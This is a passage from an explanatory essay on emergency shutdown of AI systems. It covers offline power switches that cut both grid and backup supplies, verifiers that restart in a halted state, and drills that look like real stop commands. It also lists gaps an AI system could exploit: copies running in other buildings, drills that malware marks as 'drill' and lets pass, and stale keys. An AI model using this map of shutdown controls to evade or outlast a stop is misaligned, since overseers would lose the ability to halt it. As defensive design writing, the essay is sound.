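Cutting the power requires no signature, approval or network. Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) reported that emergency crews cut all power to a burning AWS facility after the strikes in the United Arab Emirates. An AI system that controls the host also can't reach a manual switch that isn't connected to any network. The case for a local stop that doesn't depend on the stop key is therefore strong.

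Anyone who reaches the switch can misuse it, because it can't verify who ordered the stop. An angry technician or an intruder could halt the systems without approval, and so could an honest guard who believes a fake phone call. This matters, but the damage is limited. If the 10,000 systems are split evenly among ten halls with separate switches, one misuse halts 1,000 of them. Even without the switch, a person in the hall could pull out cables or damage equipment. A cover that sets off an alarm and a camera when opened would deter misuse without adding a lock that might jam.

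Data centres also have backup batteries and generators, which will probably keep the AI system running if someone cuts only the grid supply. The switch therefore has to disconnect the racks from both supplies. When power returns, the verifier should start in the halted state, or the AI system may restart.

A mistaken power cut is likely to cause more disruption than a mistaken stop command. After Microsoft restored full power to its West US data centre, services took another 17 hours to recover completely. A local power switch also leaves copies of the AI system running in other buildings. It is best kept for when a signed command has failed or there is no time to send one.

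### Rehearsing the whole chain

A health check tests whether a module has power, passes its self-tests and can sign. Passing may not show that the service is usable. A September entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes network gateways that restarted during an update and reported a healthy status before they had loaded their settings. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes, the gateways switched to stored copies of their last working settings.

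The day before, a different health check had made an outage worse. It required each copy of a program to connect to a database. The database was healthy, but the network had run out of connections, so working programs failed the check and the system kept restarting them. Service began to recover only after engineers removed the database connection from the check, more than five hours into the outage.

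A rehearsal tests everything from the first alert to the halted system, and can find faults that no check of the module would detect:

| Fault | Health check of the module | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| The module has lost the stop key | Finds it, if the check uses that key | Finds it |
| The host's certificate has expired | Misses it | Finds it |
| Two approvers have changed phone numbers | Misses it | Finds it |
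| The safe with the tokens won't open | Misses it | Finds it, if someone has to fetch the tokens |
| Some verifiers have an old public key | Misses it | Finds it, if every verifier gets a command |
| A verifier accepts the command but nothing halts | Misses it | Finds it only if the drill really halts the system |

Faults like these can last much longer than an outage because nobody is looking for them. Suppose one arises somewhere in the chain once a year on average and stays until the next drill. With yearly drills, the chain is broken about 37% of the time. Monthly drills reduce that to 4% and weekly drills to 1%. Even 1% is far above the 0.005% chance that the three modules are down together, so more frequent drills would improve availability for this operator more than better HSMs would.

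Successful drills provide only weak evidence about rare failures. After 12 successes in a row, the true chance of failure per drill could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 drills without a failure. Evidence about verifiers builds up much faster, because one harmless command can test all 10,000 of them.

Rehearsals also measure how long a stop takes. In the June 2025 outage, Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and already had a "red-button" to turn off the faulty code. According to Pingoru, the button was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began, and the code was off everywhere after 40 minutes. Google's public status system was also down, so the first notice to customers came after about an hour. An operator that coordinates approvers through its own network could check for the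 same problem by turning that network off during a drill.

The most useful drill would halt a real cluster at a time the approvers don't expect, with one of the three sites switched off. With 50 clusters and one drill a week, each cluster would halt about once a year. The drill command should look the same as a real one until it reaches the verifiers. If it contains the word "drill", malware on the host can let every drill succeed and then block a real stop command.
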